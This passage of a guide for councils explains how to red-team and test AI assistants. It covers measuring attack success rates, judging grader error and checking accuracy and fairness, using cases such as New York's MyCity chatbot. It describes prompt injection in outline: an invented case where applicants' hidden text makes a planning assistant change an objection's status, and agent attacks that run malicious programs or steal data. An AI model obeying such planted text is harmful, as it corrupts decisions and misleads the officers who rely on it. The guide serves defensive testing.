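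| Evidence | Logs of 50 attempts and copies of the case record before and after each. The attack text is in a restricted file. |
| Success rate | 6 of 50 attempts, or 12% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 24%) |
| Severity | High: it could change a planning decision, any applicant could try it, and the officer would see nothing unusual |
| Cause | The assistant reads applicants' text and can change the status of objections in the same session |
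| Owner | Planning systems manager |
| Repair | The council removed the assistant's permission to change the status of objections. The supplier marked applicants' text more clearly for the model. |
| Retest, 6 May | No status changed in 300 attempts. The summary still left out the objection in 9. |
| Outcome | Open, reduced to medium. Officers must check the list of objections themselves until the next retest. |

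The team should start the severity rating from the worst result that could reasonably follow. It can then adjust the rating for how easy the attack is, whether staff would notice and whether they could undo the damage. It should not just multiply harm by success rate, because that would give a rare leak of social care records the same score as a frequent spelling mistake.

CAISI's results show how an average success rate can hide the serious cases. Its testers tried to make an agent carry out five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded, which could enable further attacks. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argued that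 organisations should still prepare for them.

The report needs two versions, because details that help a supplier repair a fault can also help an attacker exploit it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) took this approach after its investigators got round the safeguards of four popular chatbots in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that the public report described the results but withheld the prompts and methods. A council could publish each weakness's type, severity and repair date, and keep the attack text in a restricted file.

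Majumdar and colleagues expect an organisation to track its testers' findings, prioritise them, make repairs and check that the repairs cause no new problems, though they don't expect it to fix every risk. Without these steps, they argue, the exercise is only a performance. In the invented case, the retest should include ordinary planning questions as well as the attack, since a repair that makes the model discount applicants' text might also make it ignore legitimate measurements.

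The attack then becomes part of the regression set, a fixed set of tests that the council reruns after each change to see whether old faults have returned. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this partly to save money, because software can cheaply repeat an attack that took a person days to discover. However, such sets become less informative with age. OpenAI found that its latest models had already reached the maximum score on commonly used tests of resistance to attack.

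### What a success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve a defined harmful result. If 4 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. But an attacker can keep trying, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, so after 30 failed attempts the rate could still be as high as about 10%. Even a 1% rate is worrying, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

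Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect the next. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 did not fit these assumptions, and neither do the test results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In those tests, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

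This pattern can arise when some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time on half of an assistant's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have about a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 87% if every task had a 2% rate. The lower figure gives a council little reassurance, because an attacker who finds the vulnerable tasks can concentrate on them.

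The calculations are even less reliable when attackers adapt, changing their method after seeing what fails. The 87% figure is based on every attempt having the same chance of success, but a person who has studied 99 failures may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt. The 1% bound covers only attacks like those in the test. When CAISI tried existing attacks on an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the strongest worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used one group of tasks to develop new attacks for the same, unchanged model. On tasks they had set aside, the best new attack worked 81% of the time.

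A result of zero successful attacks can also mislead when testers have tried only a few different attacks. If they repeat ten attacks 30 times each, they have made 300 attempts but tested only ten ideas. If those ten were a random sample of possible attacks, the same calculation would still allow for a success rate of up to 26% among possible attacks. In the invented finding, the best reason to believe that the assistant can no longer change an objection's status is that it no longer has permission to do so, rather than that 300 attempts failed.

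### Comparing scores

In Mulla and colleagues' data, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Both figures describe the same attackers and systems. A supplier could truthfully advertise the lower figure, but the higher one is closer to what a council needs to know about a determined attacker.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research. An earlier study had compared two ways of getting round a model's safeguards and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. The researchers then sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without any special method of attack. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that made the replies more random, and at least one reply counted as a success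 for 83% of the requests.

Grading errors can also create false differences between systems. Many exercises use a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of successes graded correctly and *f* the share of failures wrongly graded as successes, the reported rate will on average be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the grader is right about 80% of replies from each. The reported rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the grader misses more successes on the first and wrongly counts more failures as successes on the second.

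The problem is worse when few attacks succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks on the planning assistant succeed, and the grader correctly flags 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The measured success rate will be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged cases will be false alarms. A person should therefore read every flagged case, as well as a sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

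One successful attack can prove that a weakness exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not conclude that red teaming needs numbers to be useful. The GAO's tests proved weaknesses in this way, although the GAO agreed with Anthropic that they involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. A council that finds one route to a confidential file should close that route without waiting for statistical evidence. It needs statistics to show that one product is safer than another or that a repair worked.

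### Testing the model or the whole system

Tests that reach a model only through the chat box can miss its main weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7%, and indirect ones 27.1%. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. (The competition's 62,000 successes amount to only 3.4% of all attempts, below the overall average of 12.7% in the same paper, so the averages must count or weight attempts differently.)

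Newer models resist both direct and indirect attacks better, but indirect attacks still succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact ratio means little. The indirect figure is more relevant for an assistant that mainly reads strangers' documents.

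Neither figure describes a council's own system, which may be safer or less safe than the model in a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. A council that gets the model through a supplier has to ask which of those safeguards are included and what the supplier has added.

AI developers' own safety reports are a poor basis for choosing between models. VentureBeat compared the safety documents four developers had published by the end of May 2026. Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. The three that published results used different tests.

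Testing several models in the same way is more useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the 13-model competition described earlier, reports that resistance to attack differed sharply between models and did not consistently rise with capability. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Attacks developed against the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. If a supplier switches to a cheaper model, attacks that worked on a highly resistant one are a sensible place to start testing.

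A council could use these public results to rule out weak models and spend its own money testing what nobody else will, such as its documents, permissions and links to the case system. CSET suggests running the same attacks with and without a model's protections. Doing this for each of the planning assistant's filters in turn would show which ones help stop attacks and which only add cost.

### Limits of the method

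CSET's participants were concerned that people treat red teaming as a guarantee of security. An exercise can find weaknesses but cannot prove that a system has none. It also measures security without improving it, so any weaknesses it finds still have to be fixed.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, argues in *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* (2024) that testing a system and dealing with the weaknesses found makes it "safer" in the areas investigated, but not "safe" in general. A supplier's claim to have red-teamed a product is therefore incomplete unless it names those areas, the version tested and the date. MITRE recommends publishing test reports where appropriate, which would let buyers check these details.

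CSET describes red teaming as highly subjective, because the organisers predict which harms matter and then choose testers and scenarios to suit. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English. If a council's assistant also answers in Polish or Somali, an exercise conducted only in English may provide the least evidence of safety for the residents who depend on the assistant most. CSET suggests supplementing red teaming with a limited release to ordinary users, who do things that professional attackers would not think of.

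Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming starts too late. They want people to challenge a project from its beginning by asking whether it needs AI at all and whom it might harm if it works as planned. For example, attacking a finished planning assistant will not show that a better application form would have saved officers more time. A council could discuss these questions in an afternoon before it invites bids. It would still need the technical exercise, because discussion cannot establish how often a model follows instructions in hidden text.

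The broader programme proposed by Majumdar and colleagues, which runs from a system's conception to its retirement, would be hard for a small council to follow. They admit that it requires difficult coordination and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to probabilistic systems. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that even OpenAI's narrower form of red teaming takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to use it at scale. A district council with one security officer might reasonably test thoroughly for three serious harms and record the ones it left out.

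## How is a system tested under ordinary use?

A red-team exercise can prove that an assistant gives wrong answers without showing how many residents receive them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to identify failures, and field testing, which follows a system in regular use, to find out how common they are. Most people who get a wrong answer from a council's website are asking an ordinary question in their own words, such as whether they can claim a payment, rather than attacking the system.

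### The nine test modules

The UK framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* divides testing into nine modules. The table applies them to a website assistant that tells residents whether they qualify for a hardship payment. The payment is invented, but its limits (income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000) come from an example in the framework.

| Module | What testers check |
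|---|---|
| Data and input validation | The pages the assistant searches are complete, current and lawful to use |
| Functionality | It gives the right answer to people on either side of each limit, and to someone who earns exactly £20,000 |
| Bias and fairness | People with the same income and savings get the same answer whatever their name, age or district |
| Explainability and transparency | Staff can trace an answer to the page it came from |
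| Robustness and adversarial testing | It copes with strange input and resists attack |
| Performance and efficiency | It replies quickly enough on a busy day |
| System and integration | The links, the application form and the handover to the call centre all work |
| User acceptance testing and ethical review | Residents can use it, and the people responsible for it agree that it should launch |
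| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Its answers stay right as the rules, the pages and the model change |

Under the framework, the depth of testing should match the harm a system could do. A tool that corrects typing errors needs lighter checks than one that affects someone's legal rights, though even the lighter checks should cover every relevant quality.

### Questions with checked answers

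Functionality and fairness tests both need questions whose right answers the testers already know. Call-centre records and website searches are good sources because they contain questions residents have asked. Someone who knows the service writes down the facts a good answer must include, the page that supports them and the date. For example, a resident who earns £19,000 and has £6,000 saved might ask about a payment for people with incomes under £20,000 that also has a savings limit. If their savings are over the limit, the answer must tell them that they don't qualify for that reason. A reply that gave only the income limit would be true but misleading.

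*Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Westminster City Council tested an assistant for its own staff. A specialist put together 121 questions on personnel policy, read each reply and approved 107, or 88.4%. The team had set a pass mark of 80% beforehand and judged the assistant fit to deploy. The specialist approved every reply on six topics but only 71% on professional development. The same person chose the questions and graded the replies, so the result depends on one person's judgement. An 80% pass mark may also be more suitable for a personnel assistant, whose users can ask a colleague, than for one that advises the public on benefits.

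Researchers have used language models to build much larger sets of questions. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write questions from 576 government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Two researchers independently checked all 4,354 questions against the pages, and the team kept the 4,097 that both accepted. Each question had eight possible answers, at least one of them correct. Many of the wrong answers changed a threshold, deadline or condition stated on the page, and a resident who relied on such an error could lose money. A reply counted as correct only if it selected every correct answer and no wrong ones.

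Ten general-purpose assistants with web search averaged 65.6% on questions about national government and 56.7% on those about local government. The best scored 78.3% overall. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. One of the ten, GPT-5.4, already did slightly better on local questions than on national ones, but a council can't assume that a model's score on national questions applies to its own services. Liu and colleagues attributed 72.1% of the failures to problems with searching rather than gaps in the models' knowledge, which is another reason to log the pages an assistant retrieves.

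A larger set can have a less reliable answer key. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, generated 22,066 questions and answers from the UK government's website. They modelled the wording on online forum posts, because AI-written questions tend to be tidier than those written by people. Three people checked a sample of only 100 pairs. If the key contains a mistake, a correct reply loses marks. The researchers warn that policy changes will make the expected answers out of date. A council should recheck its own key whenever it changes a fee, a limit or a deadline.

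Scoring has to count refusals separately from errors, as Majithia and colleagues do. Suppose an assistant answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 80% across all the questions but 94% across those it answered. A resident who gets no answer can telephone the council, but may never find out that an answer was wrong. A report should therefore give the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

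Some questions in the set should have no answer. A resident might ask whether the hardship payment will rise next April, when the council has not decided. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested how models respond to such questions for the City of Amsterdam. They used language models to generate Dutch prompts that could not be properly answered, for example because the premise was false or a necessary detail was missing. They checked, filtered and corrected these by hand, which left 530, and measured how often each model responded that it could not answer. Among more than 30 models, GPT-5 had the highest score for factual accuracy (0.76) and the lowest on this measure (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on the same measure. A council that tests only answerable questions could therefore pick the model least likely to acknowledge that it cannot answer.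 The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting and gave them no instructions of the kind a council would add, so a finished assistant might behave differently.

Grading hundreds of free-text replies takes time, and a language model can do some of it once people have checked how well it grades. At Westminster, two people and a language model separately graded 118 test conversations with an assistant for the council's public website. The model's grades broadly matched the people's on six of seven qualities, but it graded conciseness much more harshly. The 118 conversations were too few to show whether the assistant met the council's 95% standard for safety. The model then graded 865 conversations and rated the assistant's messages as safe in 98.6% of them.

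The graders scored seven qualities: fluency, relevance, tone, conciseness, the safety of each side's messages and whether the assistant refused to help. They did not score factual correctness, so a polite, fluent and relevant reply with the wrong savings limit could have earned full marks.

### How many questions are enough

If an assistant answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 95%. A different 200 questions from the same source would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, which here is about 3 points either way. (The formula is approximate when scores are close to 100%. An exact method gives a range of about 91% to 98%.)

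The same percentage from a smaller test is much weaker evidence. In *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026), human graders judged 38 of 40 answers from a citizen-service assistant to be factually faithful. That is also 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83.1% to 99.4%. Both errors occurred because the search fetched a neighbouring procedure. At Westminster, a specialist approved all ten of a contract assistant's answers, and Knights and colleagues sensibly ran no statistical test on so few. The true error rate could still be as high as 26%, by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks.

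Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so a margin of 1.5 points would need about 800. Scores for individual topics are less certain than the overall score. If 50 of the 200 questions concern housing, a 95% score on those has a margin of about 6 points.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which questions were drawn. It does not account for mistakes in the answer key, or for a test set that leaves out the questions residents find hardest. If staff write every question while looking at a web page, they will tend to use the page's own words, and the search will find the page more easily than it would from a resident's question.

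An overall score can also hide a system's main weakness, particularly when the system sorts cases instead of answering questions. Westminster asked several models to find 23 themes in 721 comments from a satisfaction survey. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a human analyst's decisions 86.5% of the time. But most themes were absent from most comments, so a model could score well by almost always answering "absent". GPT-4o-mini scored only 38% on a measure that penalises both missed themes and false alarms. Similarly, if a council uses AI to find urgent applications and 2% of applications are urgent, a system that never marks any as urgent is 98% accurate.

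### Repeating and rewording

Because a language model's answers vary, testers should ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation. Two assistants can both be right 95% of the time but fail in different ways. One might always get the same 5% of questions wrong and the rest right, which suggests errors in the pages it draws on. The other might have a 5% chance of error on every question, so it would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 77% of the time, and correcting individual pages would do little to help.

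As with repeated attacks, asking 200 questions five times produces 1,000 replies but still tests only 200 questions.

Testers reword a question by changing its spelling, word order, capital letters or level of formality, then check that the substance of the answer stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It lets testers spot a fault without knowing the right answer, since two contradictory replies cannot both be right. Testers should also make small changes that do matter. When the resident's savings go from £4,900 to £5,100, the answer about the hardship payment should change from yes to no.

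### Comparing groups of residents

The same method can reveal unequal treatment. In 2024 staff at the City of Amsterdam took prompts that colleagues had typed into a trial chatbot, changed one word that referred to a social group and generated 100 replies to each version. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Generative AI Pilot*, the model was twice as likely to recommend the police or legal action against a noisy neighbour when the neighbour was a woman. Individual replies looked reasonable, and the difference appeared only when staff compared many of them. The method is still useful, although the model tested, GPT-3.5, is long out of date.

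The Amsterdam team counted words in the model's answers. When asked how to get a passport in the Zuid district, the model mentioned the website almost twice as often as the phone number. For Zuidoost, it mentioned them about equally. Word counts can show this difference, but someone who knows both districts would have to judge whether it disadvantages anyone.

*Evaluating Inequality in Public Service Encounters in the Age of AI* (Ma and Eckhard, 2026) describes a much larger design for German local government. It covers 8,640 conversations with twelve chatbots run by municipalities and job centres. The request stays the same while the user's gender, migration background and command of the language vary. The paper uses equivalence tests, which assess whether any gap between groups is too small to matter. This is better than looking for a significant difference and assuming equality when none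 appears, because a small study may have missed a real difference.

They also point out that the same reply may not suit everyone. Someone with limited German may need shorter sentences, so a chatbot that avoids bias by giving everyone a standard text could be less useful to that person. Testers should therefore expect the same facts for all groups, but allow the wording to differ where a user needs it.

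Comparing an assistant's accuracy across groups takes more questions than most councils expect. If an assistant scores 95% on 200 questions from one group and 90% on 200 from another, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. Using the same questions for both groups and comparing each pair of replies usually gives a clearer result, because it removes differences in how hard the questions are.

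### Running a pilot

A council can learn what residents will do with an answer by running a pilot in which it gives people a task and checks the outcome. A question set cannot show this. The UK framework suggests recording how many users complete the task without errors, how satisfied they are and what confused them. For the hardship payment, testers could describe a household to each volunteer, let them use the assistant and ask whether that household should apply. A volunteer may rate the conversation highly and still reach the wrong decision.

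Amsterdam's 2024 chatbot pilot is an early example of what a trial can and cannot reveal. The city gave 150 staff access for four weeks, and 122 of them logged in and sent 1,937 prompts. Analysts read 1,250 of the prompts and found 479 requests for facts. The system had not recorded every reply, which left 106 factual answers to check. The analysts found 62 correct and 15 wrong, and could not verify 26. The other three were "don't know" replies.

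The city reported that 62 of 106 answers (58%) were correct. Excluding answers that nobody could verify or that the model declined to give, 62 of 77 (81%) were correct. The 58% counts only the answers that analysts could confirm as correct, so the true share may have been higher. The wrong answers often came from outdated information or missing context, and the analysts advised against relying on the tool for recent municipal facts. They also noted that staff were exploring the tool's limits and knew that others might be watching, so their prompts were not typical of ordinary work. The city lost much of its evidence because the logs were incomplete, and a council can avoid this by testing the logging before the pilot starts.

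Amsterdam later built ChatAmsterdam, a staff assistant that uses GPT-4o. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a city-written filter that checks for prompts involving sensitive data or ethnic profiling and stores them for risk officers to review. The city therefore keeps collecting real cases, but only of the kinds the filter is designed to catch.

Councils can also share a pilot. In February 2026, 27 Dutch municipalities were among the first to test the Dutch language model GPT-NL in Gem, a virtual assistant for local councils, according to Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026). Sharing would let a small council see far more questions than its own residents ask, but each council would still have to check the answers against its own rules.

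Before a pilot starts, the council should decide what result would end it. New York City kept a chatbot in public "beta testing" for more than two years, and by late 2025 officials had no plans to move it out of that stage.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported how it answered questions that a small business owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the chatbot wrongly said that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash. It also said that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is true only in rare circumstances. The reporters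 needed no special access, only questions with settled legal answers, and the city could have asked the same questions before the launch.

Readers then tried the chatbot themselves. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and it told him no. Reporters then asked his question twice, word for word, and got answers very different from his. They suspected that the city was changing the chatbot at the time. Outside testers often can't tell random variation from an update, so they should at least record the time of every question.

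The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers but also seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025 the city added material from 311, its non-emergency information service.

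The city's auditors tested the chatbot again for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025. They asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer.

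Small changes in wording, such as writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the chatbot's response. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. The auditors warned that this might particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, acknowledged the inconsistencies and said that generative AI may not always produce consistent information. Language models do vary their wording, but that is a poor defence of this chatbot, because a model can word the rubbish rules differently each time without sometimes responding that it doesn't have them.

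One of the agency's own reports reviewed 48 questions from residents that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including five about childcare. It had also failed to say who the mayor was.

### What the MyCity figures can show

In its formal response to the audit, the agency said the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate and drew negative feedback on about 2.25% of its responses. The auditors calculated much less favourable figures from the agency's own data, and the two sides disagreed mostly about which denominator to use.

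| Figure | How it was calculated | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% accurate | Replies the agency judged accurate, as a share of the prompts in its recorded count | How the agency rated the replies it recorded | Whether an outsider would agree, and what happened to the other questions |
| 84.8% to 92.7% accurate | The same replies, as a share of all questions asked in August 2025 | The accuracy rate if every unrecorded question counts as a failure | Whether those questions did fail |
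| 71% negative | 50 of 70 ratings in July and August 2025 | Most people who left a rating were dissatisfied | The opinion of everyone else |
| About 2% negative | The same 50 ratings, as a share of some 2,200 questions | The smallest possible share of dissatisfied users | Whether people who left no rating were satisfied |
| 48% unanswered | 23 of the 48 questions reviewed | The chatbot missed questions within its remit | The share of all questions it missed |

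A hypothetical example shows how the first two figures can both be correct. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions, the agency's count includes 890 of them, and staff judge 848 of the replies accurate. The accuracy rate is 95.3% for the recorded questions and 84.8% for all questions. If the chatbot never replied to the other 110, the lower figure is fairer. If it replied but the system failed to record the replies, their accuracy is unknown, and the true rate could be anywhere from 84.8% to 95.8%. The agency would have to explain why its two counts differ to show which case applies.

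Both rates also depend on the agency's own grading. It left replies marked as having "room for improvement" out of its accuracy rate. How it graded refusals is just as important. If staff counted "I don't have information on that" as accurate because it contained nothing false, the chatbot could have scored well by answering very little. The auditors doubted the weekly reports for another reason: the one for August recorded no inconsistent responses, though their own tests found some easily. (The audit is not entirely consistent here, since it also credits the July and August reports with identifying inconsistent replies.)

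The ratings can't measure how common bad replies are. Only about 3% of questions received a rating, and people with a complaint may be more likely to leave one than people who got what they wanted. The auditors rightly objected that dividing by all 2,200 questions counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, but their own figure of 71% dissatisfied describes only the 70 people who responded. If each rating concerned one question, the share of questions that left someone dissatisfied could be anywhere between about 2% and 99%. The ratings are still useful for finding bad replies to investigate.

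The agency could have got a better figure from the same logs by drawing 200 of the 2,200 questions at random, having two people outside the team grade the replies, and reporting how many were right, wrong and refused. At five minutes a reply, that would take each grader about 17 hours. The agency's review of 48 questions was closer to this method than the ratings were, because staff judged whether the chatbot should have answered. But unless the agency chose those questions at random, the review cannot show that the chatbot failed to answer half of all questions.

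### The one-page summary and the end of the chatbot

The auditors recommended that the agency conduct structured tests, which they called AI red teaming, to look for flaws such as inaccurate or inconsistent responses. Much of this would count here as ordinary accuracy testing, because a tester can check for consistency by asking the same question twice, without acting as an adversary. The agency rejected the recommendation and said it already did red teaming and other tests. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

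The auditors could not tell from that page whether anyone had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place. A test from 2023 would also be weak evidence about the chatbot they examined, because the city added the 311 material in 2025. The agency may have done more testing than it documented, but without a record of the questions, replies, grades and date, the auditors could not check the agency's claim.

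Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, announced in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup noted that its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build and that its running costs were unclear. The city had taken it down by 4 February. A spokesperson for Mamdani said that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By that account, the reporters' questions from 2024 did more to end the chatbot than the audit published a few weeks earlier.

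### Two outside tests of city chatbots

Outsiders have also compared chatbots from several cities. Rudzitis and Weißmüller (2025), in *Benchmarking Municipal AI Chatbot Performance*, tested every chatbot system then in use in Dutch local government, along with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 26 prompts, varied details about the user and collected 326 exchanges. They scored the chatbots on competence, including accuracy, completeness and reliable sources, and on integrity, including lawfulness, transparency, equal treatment and privacy.

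ChatGPT-4o scored 95.7% and significantly outperformed all the municipal systems. Some of those systems fell short of basic standards of lawful and equal service, and the researchers found discriminatory responses to usernames that suggested an ethnic background. The score combines several qualities, so it doesn't mean that 95.7% of the answers were correct. The 326 exchanges were spread over all the systems and 26 prompts, which leaves only about a dozen per prompt. That is enough to expose a discriminatory reply but not to measure how often one chatbot discriminates. A general assistant that scores well on this test may also do worse on other questions, as the weak results on local government in Liu and colleagues' larger test suggest.

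In March 2026 Katryna Peart, who researches AI governance in local government, described a much smaller test in a Route Fifty commentary, *I tested 3 city AI chatbots. Here's what they actually do*. She asked the chatbots of Denver, Atlanta and Winter Haven, Florida, about crime, homelessness and similar subjects. Denver's Sunny listed five housing programmes with their eligibility rules. But when Peart asked what the city was doing about homelessness, Sunny asked for the address of the problem, as if she were reporting one. Winter Haven's chatbot could not describe the city's crime problems, but it answered the homelessness question with the number of campsites the police had removed. Atlanta's Ava turned out to be a keyword search, and its more than 50 results for homelessness included links about sewers and tree removal.

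Rudzitis and Weißmüller used fixed prompts and a scoring scheme, so another team could repeat their work and compare the results. Peart had no answer key and did not report repeating any questions, so her examples prove only that the chatbots gave those replies. She infers that someone configured Winter Haven's chatbot to emphasise enforcement, but the search may simply have found a police page first. Her choice of questions is the most useful part of her test. Residents ask about disputed policies as well as opening hours, and a council that takes its test questions from its service pages will probably leave out the ones about disputed policies.

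Peart also tried to test systems in Palo Alto, Phoenix and Detroit. Palo Alto's was offline because of a technical fault between two suppliers, and the other two required an app or a phone. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are now working with cities in Southern California on shared tools for evaluating chatbots, according to UC Irvine (2026). Bill Maurer, who leads the project, says cities still concentrate on basic operational measures, not on whether chatbots help residents understand their rights. The project has $30,000 and runs until May 2027.

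## Who should carry out the tests?

A supplier can test its own product more cheaply than anyone else, but it may lose sales if the results are bad. Residents don't have that conflict of interest, but they cannot see what the system is allowed to do or what its logs contain. Every possible tester has a limitation like these, so a council needs more than one tester.

| Tester | Independence | Access | Skill | Local knowledge | Cost to the council |
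|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Low | Full for its own product, little for the council's records | Usually high | Low | Often part of the price |
| In-house staff | Medium, since colleagues may have chosen the product | Full on the council's side | Strong on the service, often weak on AI | High | Staff time |
| Shared regional or national team | High, unless it also negotiated the purchase | Whatever councils and suppliers allow | Can afford specialists | Medium | Low when many councils share it |
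| Independent firm | High if the council hires it, lower if the supplier does | Whatever the contract allows | High for attacks | Low | High |
| Public auditor | Very high | Strong powers to see records, but often only after the purchase | Strong on evidence, variable on AI | Medium | Little direct charge |
| Residents | High | The public side only | Experience of the service | Very high | Payment and staff to organise them |

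An outside firm's independence depends on who pays it and who receives its report. If the supplier hires the firm, the supplier can narrow the scope of the tests and decide which results to pass on to the council.

### Two purchases in Ontario

Councils have good reason to leave much of the testing to suppliers. Suppliers can see inside the product, they can run a test once for hundreds of customers, and they have to make most of the repairs. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes two purchases that relied heavily on suppliers. Both purchases were provincial, but councils buy similar products.

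The province bought the Document Verification Service so that residents could prove their identity online before using government services. A resident takes a live video, and facial recognition software checks that they are a real person and the person they claim to be. The ministry in charge had two test reports from the supplier. The 2022 test covered 214 people, a group the supplier described in its report as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The 2023 test checked whether the software could detect a fake face, but it covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

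A sample of 214 may give a fair idea of the overall error rate but almost no information about a particular group. Suppose 11 of the 214 belonged to one ethnic minority, and the system correctly accepted all 11. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, it could wrongly reject up to 24% of people in that group. To bring that limit down to 2%, the supplier would have to test about 150 people from the group with no wrongful rejections.

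The ministry did not challenge the reports. At the time of the audit, it had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after the launch. The supplier had disclosed the small sample, so the case is better evidence of a buyer failing to act on a report than of a supplier hiding a fault. The auditors found a risk of unequal treatment but no residents whom the system had turned away, because the province had not yet announced a launch date. The ministry has since told the auditors that it adopted a phased launch, tests with diverse users and an in-person alternative, but they have not verified this.

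The other purchase was AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical consultation into notes. This time the buyer, the provincial procurement agency Supply Ontario, did run a test. It sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. All 20 suppliers the agency later approved had made errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation.

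These errors made little difference because accuracy was worth only 4% of the points, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. A supplier could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still received 407 of the 530 points, more than the 371 needed for approval. Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General of Ontario's advice to give these criteria more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

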